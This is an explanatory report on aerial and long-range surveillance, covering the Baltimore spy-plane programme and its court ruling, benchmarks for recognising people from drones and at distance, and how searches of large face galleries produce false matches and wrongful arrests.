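Operators of the Predator, an earlier US drone, had to choose between a detailed view of a small area and a coarse view of a large one. ARGUS-IS partly removes that choice by letting operators open several windows at once without losing sight of the rest of the area. But each window is cropped from the large picture, so a face in it is still one pixel wide.

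A second camera with a long lens can add detail. The wide camera detects a moving person, and software converts the person's position in the picture into angles for the second camera. Because the person keeps walking, the software also has to predict where they will be once the camera has turned. The second camera then turns, zooms in and takes pictures while the wide camera keeps track of everyone else.

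This arrangement examines people one or a few at a time. At 250 px/m, a frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels covers about 15 by 9 m. If the camera spends 5 seconds on each person, a square with 300 people takes 25 minutes, and some of them will have left or will be facing away when the camera reaches them.

Distance also makes aiming harder. From 100 m, the narrow frame is about 9° wide, and an aiming error of 0.1° shifts it by 17 cm. From 5,300 m, it is 0.17° wide, and the same error shifts it by 9 m, enough to leave a person at its centre out of the frame.

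Sierra Nevada Corporation describes a "tip and cue" function in Gorgon Stare, in which a message from another sensor automatically opens a live window over a location. This directs the operators' attention faster, but the detail still comes from the wide camera. A system can also use narrow cameras that others have already installed on the ground, as Baltimore did.

### The Baltimore surveillance planes

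Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, first filmed Baltimore from the air for the city's police in 2016, without the public's knowledge. The police ended the flights after a press report. A second, publicly announced programme, Aerial Investigation Research, flew from May to October 2020 with funding from Arnold Ventures, a private foundation. It supported investigations of murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings.

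The facts come mainly from the court case that followed and from an independent audit. Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs (2020) attached the audit to their *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae*. Their centre at New York University had carried it out under an agreement between the police and the company.

The cameras took one picture a second, and each picture covered about 32 square miles (83 km²) with roughly 600 million pixels. One pixel covered about 1.45 square feet, a square 37 cm on each side, so the density was 2.7 px/m and a face was less than half a pixel wide. A person seen from above covered one pixel or a few. Analysts could find it hard to tell a person from a bush until the person moved. They could sometimes tell a light shirt from a dark one, but they could not tell a person's race.

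According to the audit, vehicles covered 15 to 20 pixels, but at the nominal ground sample distance a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide should cover about 60. Either the real detail was coarser than the nominal figure or the vehicle pixel count is a rough estimate. Analysts could often see which way a vehicle faced, and sometimes its colour and whether it had a sunroof.

The contract, not the technology, limited the resolution to one pixel per person. The company preferred wide coverage to detail and also presented the limit as protecting privacy. Even without the limit, the camera could not have shown faces across the city. Its 600 million pixels would cover about a sixth of the area at a GSD of 15 cm, and little more than one football pitch at 250 px/m.

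### From a dot to a name

The analysts followed people by hand, starting from the place and time of a crime. They marked a dot in one picture and found it again in the next or previous one. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 4 pixels between pictures, so the dot is easy to find again on an empty street. A car at 50 km/h moves 38 pixels, or about three car lengths, and in dense traffic an analyst can end up following the wrong car. Friedman and colleagues report that an hour of imagery took at least two hours of analysis for each person, and that analysts lost some tracks because of cloud or traffic.

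A track from the plane's images showed when the dot passed a street camera or number plate reader. The analysts could then retrieve the ground camera's picture for that moment, which might show a face, clothing or a plate. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the aerial images would have been far less valuable to the police without the ground devices.

Ground cameras also let analysts resume tracking after a gap. The planes flew only in daylight, but a plate reader could find a car again the next day. In one investigation, analysts followed a vehicle over three days and listed 11 places where it stopped. In another, they watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. The city's lawyers had told the court that the police could retrace at most 12 hours of movement.

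### Results and the court ruling

RAND's *Preliminary Findings from the Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (2021) found that the programme provided evidence on only 10% of the crimes it was meant to help solve. One reason was the daylight limit. Another was that the programme began with one plane, added a second after nearly two months and never used the planned third.

RAND then looked at crimes that police had not solved within a day, because many crimes solved sooner end in an arrest at or near the scene. Police solved the cases with aerial evidence at a rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the programme may have helped to solve 11 more serious crimes in six months. The comparison may overstate the planes' benefit, because aerial evidence exists only for daytime crimes in the areas they covered, and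 such crimes may also have more witnesses. RAND drew no conclusion about overall effectiveness, which depends on whether crime moved to the night and whether other investigations lost resources.

Community activists had sued before the first flight. The trial court refused to stop the programme, partly because the images showed people only as tiny dots and nightly gaps in coverage would prevent tracking over several days. A panel of three appeal judges agreed in November 2020. All 15 judges of the Fourth Circuit then reheard the case and reversed the decision by 8 votes to 7 in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The majority held that the police carry out a search when they access the aerial data, and that doing so without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

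The argument depended on what a series of low-resolution pictures reveals. Most people start and end the day at home, so a dot that returns to the same house each evening is probably someone who lives there. The majority wrote that such habits, combined with other information, would often be enough "to deduce the people behind the pixels". Stanley had made the same argument about ARGUS-IS in 2013.

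The court also relied on a study of mobile phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. The study is weaker evidence for aerial images than for phones, because a phone record follows one device for months, whereas the court acknowledged that aerial tracks often lasted only a few hours. Singling out a record also doesn't reveal the person's name. But the police could use addresses, plate readers and street cameras to connect tracks to names, and the pilot showed that analysts could link tracks across days.

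By the time of the ruling, the city had ended the programme and deleted all but about 14% of the images, which it kept for some 200 cases. The appeal concerned a preliminary order against using that data, so the court ruled before any trial. The majority nevertheless rejected the argument that limiting resolution protects privacy sufficiently, writing that once the police have identified a dot, "its blurred image does little to shield against an invasion into its movements".

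## How accurately are people recognised from drones and at long range?

With a long zoom lens, face recognition networks miss fewer than 3% of true matches when people face a camera 100 m away. Without the zoom, results at the same distance range from about 80% success to little better than guessing. In NIST's tests, recognition still worked at 300 m in strong turbulence but was much worse from 650 m. Recognition from drones is harder still, because the camera looks down on people who are usually not facing it. On the main public drone benchmark, published scores for people filmed covertly remain below 50%. Software can also use body shape and gait, which work well for producing a shortlist but are much less reliable for naming someone.

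### Early drone benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues consider DroneSURF (2019) the most realistic dataset for recognising faces from drones. It has 200 videos of 58 people. The people cooperate with the drone in the active videos, and it films them covertly in the passive ones. The best early method they report identified the right person in 24.25% of active cases and 3.72% of passive ones. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time.

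Careful cropping of the faces before recognition raised the scores to 60.87% on active videos and 45.84% on passive ones, removing 48% and 44% of the errors. Cropping adds no pixels, so many of the errors must have arisen before the recognition network received a usable face. The software had probably missed the face or cropped it so badly that the eyes were far from the position the network was trained on. The remaining errors probably come from small, blurred or turned faces.

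Later methods have improved most at recognising people who cooperate. ProxyFusion, from 2024, reached 83.33% on active videos but only 13.54% on passive ones, while EfficientFaceV2S, from 2025, reached 61.3% and 43.0%. The two methods were probably tested differently, because ProxyFusion's scores are multiples of 1/96, as 96 searches would give, and EfficientFaceV2S's are not. The survey's summary table also lists the best early method at 39.16% and 13.04%, well above the figures in its text. DroneSURF scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

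The surveillance benchmark IJB-S also includes drone footage. The best method tested on that footage ranked the right person first in 7.63% of searches when everyone searched for was in the gallery, and in 3.13% when some people were not. Nguyen and colleagues note that none of these early methods had a way to handle the particular problems of aerial footage.

Lakshminarayana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Face Frontalization using Commodity Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, found that face detection from a hobby drone at eye level got worse quickly beyond about 3 m. The drone streamed video at only 640 by 368 pixels but stored pictures at 1920 by 1080, about nine times as many pixels, so they used the stored pictures. They also had the drone approach the person and move round to the front of the face. This can work for someone who accepts a drone 1.5 m away, but not for covert surveillance.

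### The BRIAR programme

Most current evidence on long-range recognition comes from Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to IARPA's programme summary, *BRIAR* (2025), it began in November 2021 and was planned to last 48 months. It aims to develop software that recognises people from 300 m or more, through turbulence, or from platforms with a downward viewing angle of 20° or more.

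The first release of the BRIAR dataset, in 2023, had 1,055 people, according to *FarSight* (2023), which introduced a recognition system built for the programme. After four collections it had 1,760, according to *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Cornett, Glenn and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 587 appear only in indoor pictures and serve as extra faces in the gallery. The others stood, walked and carried boxes in a 10 m square while cameras on the ground, masts, rooftops and drones filmed them from up to 1,000 m away, at angles of up to 50°. Cold and snow damaged some of the sensors during a collection near Chicago in January 2023. Outside researchers need the US government's approval to use the data, so few can check the results.

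Aykac, Brogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios*, tested five systems on clips of 5 to 15 seconds, sorted into "missions" such as long-range faces, elevated cameras and drones. At close range, whole-body recognition was very accurate. At long range, the systems did well even with cameras poorly set up for recognition, and on that footage most did better with the body alone than with the face alone. The drone results are the least certain because that mission had only 238 clips of 44 people, compared with 1,351 clips of 226 people for long-range faces.

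BRIAR's scores depend on what counts as a usable face. The evaluators put a clip in the "face included" group if the head was at least 20 pixels high and turned no more than 110° from the camera, so the group includes people in full profile. If a head is 23 cm high, 20 pixels correspond to about 87 px/m and an interpupillary distance (IPD) of 5 or 6 pixels, at which recognition of shrunken mugshots broke down. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) gives BRIAR's IPD range as 15 to 100 pixels, so the rule admits much smaller faces than the paper describes.

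### Zoom and pixels at 100 m

A longer lens can make up for distance. With pixels 2.5 micrometres wide, a camera needs a focal length of 19 cm to capture 250 px/m at 300 m, 41 cm at 650 m and 63 cm at 1,000 m.

In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people at 100 m with and without a zoom lens. The gallery pictures came from phone cameras, as they might if travellers registered before reaching a border. The researchers tested four networks, using another dataset to set thresholds for the false match rates (FMR) in the table.

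| Camera at 100 m | IPD (px) | Density (px/m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third floor, zoom | 55 | 870 | 0.6–2.5% of same-person pairs missed at an FMR of 0.1% |
| Ground floor, no zoom | 4 | 63 | At best about 80% of same-person pairs accepted at an FMR of 1% |
| Third floor, no zoom | 4 | 63 | Equal error rate of 37–44% (guessing gives 50%) |

The images in the first and last rows were taken from the same distance and height, so the difference is mostly due to the lens. Pixel count is not the only cause, because the zoom camera took uncompressed stills of people who had stopped to face it, while the other images came from video.

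The 80% in the middle row comes from a test that used 40 frames of each person, ten gallery pictures and a lenient threshold, with a false match rate of 1%. At that rate, a search of a gallery of 1,000 people would return a false match for nearly every stranger. The result therefore doesn't contradict the near-total failure, at a strict threshold, of mugshots with 5 pixels between the eyes.

The different cameras and the smaller number of gallery pictures are more likely reasons for the gap between the two floors than the elevated view. Komaty and colleagues attribute part of the failure from the third floor to that view, but a camera 9 to 10 m up looks down by only about 5° at a person 100 m away.

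In another test, people walked towards the ground-floor camera from 100 m to 3 m, and their IPD grew from 4 to 115 pixels. All four networks were nearly perfect at close range and unreliable at the longest distances. With a stricter threshold, accuracy collapsed at a shorter distance from the camera. EdgeFace, a compact network, did better throughout than LVFace, which is about eight times its size. LVFace's embeddings also changed more than EdgeFace's when Hurtik and Sochor reduced the size of sharp faces. A network that excels on good portraits is therefore not necessarily the best for distant faces.

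### Turbulence

Air of different temperatures bends light by different amounts. As pockets of warm and cool air drift between the camera and the subject, they blur parts of the face and shift them in different directions, and this distortion changes from moment to moment.

The formula for the Fried parameter gives the smallest detail that turbulence lets through. The size of this detail grows with the distance to the power of 1.6, so it roughly triples when the distance doubles. The table gives the number of details of this size that fit between a person's pupils, which can be compared with an IPD in pixels. Liu and colleagues give the turbulence strength Cₙ² in BRIAR as 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ m^(−2/3), and the table uses 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴. The last column shows the diffraction limit in still air for a lens opening of 10 cm.

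| Distance (m) | Elements between the pupils, Cₙ² = 10⁻¹⁴ | Elements between the pupils, Cₙ² = 10⁻¹⁵ | Elements between the pupils, still air, 10 cm lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18 | 71 | 31 |
| 650 | 5 | 21 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 9 |

In controlled tests, errors began to rise when the interpupillary distance (IPD) fell to between 30 and 20 pixels, and recognition broke down between about 10 and 5 pixels. Based on these thresholds, strong turbulence should make recognition harder at 300 m and nearly impossible at 650 m.

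NIST's long-range test in 2024 gave a similar result. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 m even with high turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 m and above. The people cooperated, the cameras had long lenses, and the software searched a gallery of 48,000 with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%. Uncooperative people would be harder to recognise at every distance.

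NIST classed the turbulence only as low or high, so the agreement with the table is only a plausibility check. Turbulence may not be the only cause of the drop at 650 m. In the table, a modest lens loses a lot of detail at that distance even in still air. Cameras also shake more at long range, as *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2023) reports for the BRIAR videos, and a longer lens magnifies the shake.

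Software that removes turbulence has helped only a little so far. Liu and colleagues' program combines several frames of a face, and they trained it together with the recognition network so that it would preserve identity. With this program, the share of enrolled people missed at an FPIR of 1% fell from 52.4% to 49.9%. An earlier version that restored every clip lowered the share of searches with the right person in the top 20 from 87.3% to 86.5%. Adding a classifier that skipped restoration where it seemed unnecessary raised that share to 87.7%. The test clips include footage from elevated cameras and drones, some of it shot through little turbulence, so the average may understate the benefit on the most distorted clips.

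### Recognition without a readable face

When the face is too small or turned away, software can compare body shape (build and proportions) or gait (the way a person walks). Gait programs usually work from a series of silhouettes. Liu and colleagues' system, the current version of FarSight, compares face, gait and body shape separately and combines the three scores.

The weight of each score depends on the quality of the face image, which the system estimates as a number between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.2, a formula that favours the face contributes a fifth of the final score, and one that favours gait and body shape contributes the other four fifths. A blurred face therefore has little influence on the result.

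The next table gives results for 424 people filmed at long range, from elevated cameras and from drones. They wore different clothes in the gallery pictures. "Readable" means BRIAR's face-included group.

| Compared features | Same-person pairs accepted at an FMR of 0.1%, face readable | Same-person pairs accepted at an FMR of 0.1%, face unreadable | Enrolled people missed at an FPIR of 1%, face readable | Enrolled people missed at an FPIR of 1%, face unreadable |
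|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 30.7% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 61.2% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 47.8% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 83.1% | 65.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Gait recognition was almost as accurate without a readable face as with one, while face recognition accepted less than half as many pairs. But body features are not distinctive enough for a strict watchlist. When the face was unreadable, the combined system missed 69% of enrolled people in galleries of about 880. It still ranked the right person in the top 20 in 91% of searches. This may be useful to an analyst who can check 20 candidates, but the system also returns 20 candidates for someone who is not enrolled.

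FarSight's gait score may reflect more than how people walk, because the gait module uses a large general-purpose vision network that could also pick up features such as build or hair. The module's accuracy on pairs with a readable face was 66.3%, compared with 18.9% for the gait module in the first version of FarSight.

NIST also tested FarSight on BRIAR's face-included clips in 2025, using only face recognition. FarSight missed 32% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 1%. STR, the only other development team still in the programme, missed 54%, and two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The galleries in this test averaged 559 people and included sharp, mugshot-like pictures. Those pictures probably explain most of the difference from the 57.1% in the table, which comes from galleries without them.

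### Changes of clothing

Clothing makes up most of the pixels on a distant person, so a program trained on pictures from one day can learn to recognise the clothes instead of the person. BRIAR avoids this by giving each person different clothes in the gallery and the test clips. Komaty and colleagues tested the effect of clothing directly by recording 70 people in two sessions several weeks apart. The gallery held one normal walk from one session, and the software searched it with walks from the other, seen from a different direction. The table shows how often the best network for each camera position ranked the right person first.

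| Second session | Third-floor camera (GaitBase) | Ground-floor camera (DeepGaitV2) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walk | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Talking on the phone | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Carrying a bag | 23.3% | 25.0% |
| Different jacket | 24.0% | 23.8% |

Changing the jacket lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, but recognition was already difficult on the normal walk. People probably wore different clothes on the two days, so the first row may already include part of the effect of changing clothes. Guessing among 70 people would be right 1.4% of the time.

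These scores are much lower than FarSight's. FarSight's developers trained it on footage of other people from the same programme, and its gallery held several videos of each person. Komaty and colleagues used published networks without retraining them on their own footage, so their results are closer to what a buyer would get at a new site.

Clothing has a larger effect when the drone looks down steeply. Nguyen and colleagues list results for a method called V-Distill on DroneGait, a dataset of 96 people. At pitch angles of 60° to 80°, it recognised 81.0% of people walking normally, 63.7% of those carrying a bag and 48.1% of those in different clothes. From above, the camera mainly captures the shoulders, and a coat changes their outline.

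Results on the drone dataset p-DESTRE support the same conclusion. A standard method with extra training images reached 83.7% in ordinary matching. A combination of face and body features reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 34.9% when matching people across different days, between which they could change clothes. The methods differ and the measures may too, so the two results are only roughly comparable. But the drone flew at just 5 to 6 m, so a lack of pixels is unlikely to explain the gap.

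### Matching people between drones and ground cameras

Re-identification means finding the same person in footage from another camera, without giving a name. It can link a figure in a drone video to footage from a street camera with a better view, as analysts in Baltimore did by hand.

Recognition from drones works well when the drone flies low. On AG-ReID, a dataset filmed partly by drones flying at 15 to 45 m, Nguyen and colleagues list a method that ranks the right person first in about 85% of searches, whether the search image comes from the drone or the ground.

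Recognition is much less accurate at greater heights and when people have changed clothes. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that used drone footage of 371 people, filmed from heights of 5.8 to 120 m. The people wore different outfits in two outdoor sessions, and ground cameras filmed them indoors. The table gives the scores of the winning team, which led on every measure.

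| Probe | Gallery | Right person first | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Ground | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| Ground | Drone | 69.7% | 35.4% |
| Drone | Drone | 25.4% | 20.1% |

When the probe came from a ground camera, the software often found one drone video of the right person but ranked many of that person's other drone videos low. Matching one drone video with another was hardest because both videos lacked detail.

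Height had the largest effect. When drone footage was matched against ground footage, the competitors' average mAP fell from 33.2% at low altitude to 17.7% at very high altitude. When it was matched against other drone footage, mAP fell from 23.1% to 6.6%. At 120 m, a drone camera 3840 pixels wide with a 70° lens captures about 23 px/m when it looks straight down, so a person's shoulders are about 10 pixels wide. Hambarde and colleagues conclude that recognition then depends on body shape and overall colour. They expect an mAP of only 10% to 15% when very high altitude, a straight-down view and long distance are combined.

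The averages at different heights are useful mainly as trends, because those for drone probes and a ground gallery are all below the competitors' average overall score of about 38%. This would be impossible if Hambarde and colleagues had calculated both in the same way.

### The effect of pitch angle

In the competition, average mAP for drone probes matched against a ground gallery fell from 29.1% at a pitch angle of 30° to 25.7% at 90°, much less than the drop with height.

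However, the effects of height and angle overlap. A drone looking down at 30° is only 69 m up at 120 m, the greatest horizontal distance in the dataset. All the footage from above 80 m therefore comes from steeper angles, so the drop with height includes some effect of the angle. The 3.4-point difference between angles may also include an effect of height. Since even this combined difference is small, lost pixels probably account for most of the decline with height.

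Gait recognition depends much more on the camera's pitch. On DroneGait, the CVVNet method recognised 88.9% of people walking normally at 30° to 60°, but only 34.3% at 60° to 80°. V-Distill recognised 81.0% at the steeper angles, so the loss depends on the method, unless the two studies ran the test differently. From almost overhead, the body hides the legs, which provide most of the movement that a gait program compares.

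For faces, Aykac and colleagues' evaluation comes closest to isolating the effect of pitch. They compared eye-level cameras 4 to 17 m from the person with raised cameras at 6 to 13 m that looked down at more than 12°. The distances were similar and short enough to make turbulence negligible. The systems did worse with the raised cameras, although the newly developed ones did significantly better than a baseline that had not been updated for steep views. The drone clips in the evaluation cannot isolate pitch because the drone's height, angle and speed all varied.

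## What errors follow when a low-resolution face is searched against many people?

When a low-resolution face is searched against a large gallery, a system with a strict threshold misses most of the people it should find. A system that always returns its best candidates also includes people unconnected to the footage, and the larger the gallery, the more closely those people resemble the person in the footage. Police in the United States have arrested innocent people after such searches.

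### False matches and gallery size

A search of N photographs returns N × FMR false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

A Michigan police search covered 49 million photographs, and the largest commercial database holds more than 70 billion (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*). The table applies the formulas to these two gallery sizes and to two smaller ones.

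| Photographs in the gallery | False matches at an FMR of one in a million | Chance of at least one | False matches at an FMR of one in 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 49 million | 49 | nearly 100% | 4,900 | nearly 100% |
| 70 billion | 70,000 | nearly 100% | 7 million | nearly 100% |

An FMR of one in 10,000, which Merino and colleagues used for ArcFace, is reasonable for comparing two photographs. In the Michigan database, each search at that rate would return thousands of strangers. Keeping the FPIR at 1% there would require an FMR of about one in 5 billion. The best algorithms can work at such low rates with good portraits. In NIST's search of 12 million people at an FPIR of 0.1%, the formula implies an FMR of about one in 12 billion, and the two best algorithms still found at least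 95% of enrolled people. A small, blurred face rarely scores high enough to match at such a strict setting.

Real comparisons are not independent. Michigan has about 10 million residents, so many of them must appear several times among 49 million photographs, and someone who resembles the probe in one photograph will often resemble it in another. The average number of false matches is still N × FMR, because averages add up whether or not the comparisons are related. But the false matches cluster, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

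### Right and wrong alerts in a crowd

A live system searches a much smaller gallery, but it runs a search for every face that passes. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system has an FPIR of 0.1% and an FNIR of 20%. It raises about 100 false alerts and 8 true ones, so only about 7% of its alerts are right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = W(1 − FNIR) / (W(1 − FNIR) + C × FPIR)

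where W is the number of wanted people who pass and C is the number of other people.

| FPIR | FNIR | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 20% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

When mugshots were shrunk to 6 pixels between the pupils, searches with a fixed threshold had a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of about 70%, meaning they missed about 70% of the people who were in the database. At lower resolution, an alert is therefore less likely to be correct even if the number of false alerts stays the same, because there are fewer true alerts.

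A much larger share of the same system's alerts would be correct at a checkpoint where a tenth of the people were wanted. That share also depends on how common wanted people are, so a 0.1% false positive rate does not mean that 99.9% of alerts are right. Shortening the watchlist reduces false alerts, because at a given threshold the FPIR falls roughly in proportion to the number of faces on it.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to poor images

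NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system uses one fixed threshold because it usually cannot adapt to the person in the probe image. It also warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match.

Pangelinan and colleagues found that the best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across 36 combinations of gallery and probe quality, and that it depended far more on the probe than on the gallery. It was 0.46 to 0.52 for sharp mugshot probes and 0.30 to 0.33 for mugshot probes with about 5 pixels between the pupils. A score of 0.40 is therefore well below the threshold for a sharp probe and well above it for a very small one.

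Bhatta and colleagues found that blur, like low resolution, lowers the similarity scores between images of the same person, so at a fixed threshold it mainly causes misses. In searches without a threshold, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first for more than 1% of enrolled women at the heaviest blur, compared with over 10% at the smallest face size.

Other defects raise the number of false matches even at a fixed threshold. In tests by Cuellar and colleagues, images with low contrast or too much brightness could produce many false matches, perhaps because washed-out faces look more alike. Most of the false matches in their tests came from images near the original quality, and they point out that an investigator is least likely to doubt a result from such images.

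Sunglasses and low resolution together reduce accuracy more than either does alone. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, digitally added sunglasses to 15,088 good photographs. This lowered same-person scores about as much as shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels, which leaves roughly 12 pixels between the pupils. For ArcFace and women's faces, d′ fell by 2.6 with sunglasses, 2.6 with low resolution and 4.4 with both. An image with just enough pixels to identify a bare face may therefore be useless when the person wears dark glasses. Adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs as well recovered about 38% of the lost accuracy.

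Pangelinan and colleagues propose dropping the threshold. Their method searches the gallery with ten networks and accepts a result only if all ten rank the same person first. The networks have the same design and training photographs and differ only in their random starting values. If the person being searched for is in the gallery, most of the networks should rank them first, but otherwise each network tends to pick a different lookalike.

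With 5 pixels between the pupils, the ten networks agreed on a name for 28% to 46% of enrolled people and about 2% of strangers. When they agreed on an enrolled person, the name was right at least 97% of the time. Overall accuracy was no better than with a threshold tuned to each condition, but operators can't tune a threshold that way. The method would still be unsuitable for a crowd, because falsely matching 2% of 100,000 strangers would produce 2,000 false alerts. The galleries held at most about 13,000 people. In a gallery of millions, ten similar networks might well agree on the same very close lookalike.

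### Differences between demographic groups

False matches are mainly with people of the same sex and ethnic origin as the person in the probe image. In the experiments in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), false matches were about ten times as common within these groups as between them. The number of people in the gallery from the same group as the person being searched for is therefore a better guide to the risk than the size of the whole gallery. When women made up most of the gallery, false matches for women rose quickly as it grew, and a gallery of mostly men put men at a disadvantage.

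NIST searched good application photographs against a gallery of 349,746 people. For one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times higher for women born in East Asia than for women born in Eastern Europe, and about 19 times higher for women born in West Africa.

The make-up of the gallery explains only a small part of this. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women (94,115) as East European women (27,994). If nearly all false matches fall within a group, the algorithm was still about 60 times more likely to confuse two East Asian women than two East European women. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so their 19-fold FPIR implies about 50 times as many false matches per comparison as for East European women. These figures are for one algorithm and cannot be applied to others.

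In tests by Cuellar and colleagues, false positives were generally most common for Black women and least common for white men. As image quality fell, these gaps narrowed, but the gaps in misses widened, to the disadvantage of Black and Asian women. These results do not conflict with Bhatta and colleagues' finding that sex mattered more than race, because that finding comes from searches without a threshold.

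### Candidate lists, examiners and witnesses

A presentation by Grother, who runs NIST's tests, distinguishes "lights out" systems, which act on any score above a threshold, from investigative searches, which set no threshold and return a list for a person to review. If the offender is not enrolled, everyone on that list is innocent, but the list looks the same as it would if the offender were enrolled.

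The reviewer is a weak safeguard. People compare small faces poorly, and they also make mistakes when choosing from a list of candidates. In a test by White and colleagues, cited by Argueta and colleagues, professional examiners given the eight passport pictures most similar to a probe picked correctly about 70% of the time. Heyer and colleagues found that longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices. According to Clothier and colleagues, more accurate software makes the task harder because the wrong candidates it returns look more like the right one.

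Some police forces have also altered poor probe images before searching. Cuellar and colleagues describe an officer who pasted features from sharp pictures onto a poor image of a suspect, so the search was for a composite face that belongs to no real person.

The next step is often a photo lineup, in which a witness sees the suspect among five people known to be innocent. Argueta and colleagues tested whether gallery size affects this step. Over two rounds, 104 students studied photographs of a man and then viewed six faces, one at a time. In some lineups, the man was replaced by his closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots.

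| Gallery | Mean similarity of the lookalike to the man | Students who picked the lookalike | Students who correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 9% | 56% |
| 24,000 | 0.41 | 20% | 38% |

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, searching a gallery of 24,000 should produce about 2.4 false matches. Consistent with this, the average lookalike scored above 0.356, the similarity threshold that gave ArcFace this false match rate in Merino and colleagues' test. Students who picked someone were more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one.

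The lineups with the largest gallery used some different men from the others, and there were only eight men in all, so the choice of faces may explain some of the jump. But police databases are thousands of times larger than 24,000, so they should supply closer lookalikes. A witness who picks the suspect from such a lineup adds little independent evidence, because the software chose the suspect for looking like the offender.

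### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a shop theft he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had searched 49 million photographs for a match to a poor still from the shop's security video. One recognition program returned a list of 243 pictures, and the examiner chose the ninth, which came from Williams's expired driving licence. His current licence photograph was not on the list. A witness later picked him out of a photo lineup.

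Ranking ninth out of 49 million pictures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every search has a ninth result, and the program rated eight other pictures as more similar. At most a few of the 243 pictures on the list can have shown the thief. If he had three photographs in the database and all of them made the list, the remaining 240 showed other people.

The missing licence photograph correctly suggested that the man in the video was not Williams, and noticing it required no new software. If the man had been Williams, both of his pictures should have had a good chance of ranking high. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) presents a method based on this idea, which uses the ranks of the top candidate's other pictures to judge whether the person being searched for is enrolled. The sign is weaker with a poor probe image, because its scores against the right person are low and erratic.

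With a threshold strict enough for 49 million photographs, the search would probably have returned nobody. That would have been the correct result for Williams, though the search might also have missed the thief. Detroit settled his lawsuit, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, in 2024 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone. Argueta and colleagues quote an Indiana law, in force since 2026, that bars police from holding a lineup with a suspect found by face recognition unless other evidence supports the suspicion.

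### Rite Aid

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition to alert staff to people the company suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. The FTC said the system had generated "thousands of false-positive matches" and faulted the company for using low-quality images.

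The number of false alerts alone does not show that the software was unusually inaccurate. A chain with 10 million customer visits and an FPIR of 0.1% would have 10,000 false alerts. But a shop gets few true alerts by comparison, and its staff have neither the training nor the time to check each alert. Poor gallery pictures make this worse, because the operator must either miss nearly everyone in the gallery or lower the threshold for everybody who walks in, which causes more false alerts.

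### Live face recognition by police

London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from about 3.1 million faces scanned by live face recognition in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, the crowd of 100,000 in the example would produce 0.3 false alerts alongside the 8 true ones, and 96% of alerts would be right. Most alerts from a live system can therefore be right even when few of the people scanned are being sought, provided the false positive rate is low enough.

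The count is a limited measure of accuracy because it includes only alerts that officers recognised as false and leaves out wanted people who walked past unnoticed. Any force can reduce its false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more wanted people. The count is also not broken down by the number of pixels in each face, so it cannot support a claim about small or distant faces.

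In June 2026 the force said it would extend its use of live face recognition and drones. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

Cuellar and colleagues defend face recognition more specifically, arguing that it makes fewer errors than forensic methods that courts already accept. They list a false positive rate of 0.0001% for faces, 0.1% for fingerprints and about 1% for firearms. The figure for faces is for a single comparison using good photographs. At that rate, one in a million, a search of the Michigan database gives 49 false matches. The comparison with other forensic methods is fair for checking one named suspect against a clear picture, but not for searching millions of people with a poor one.

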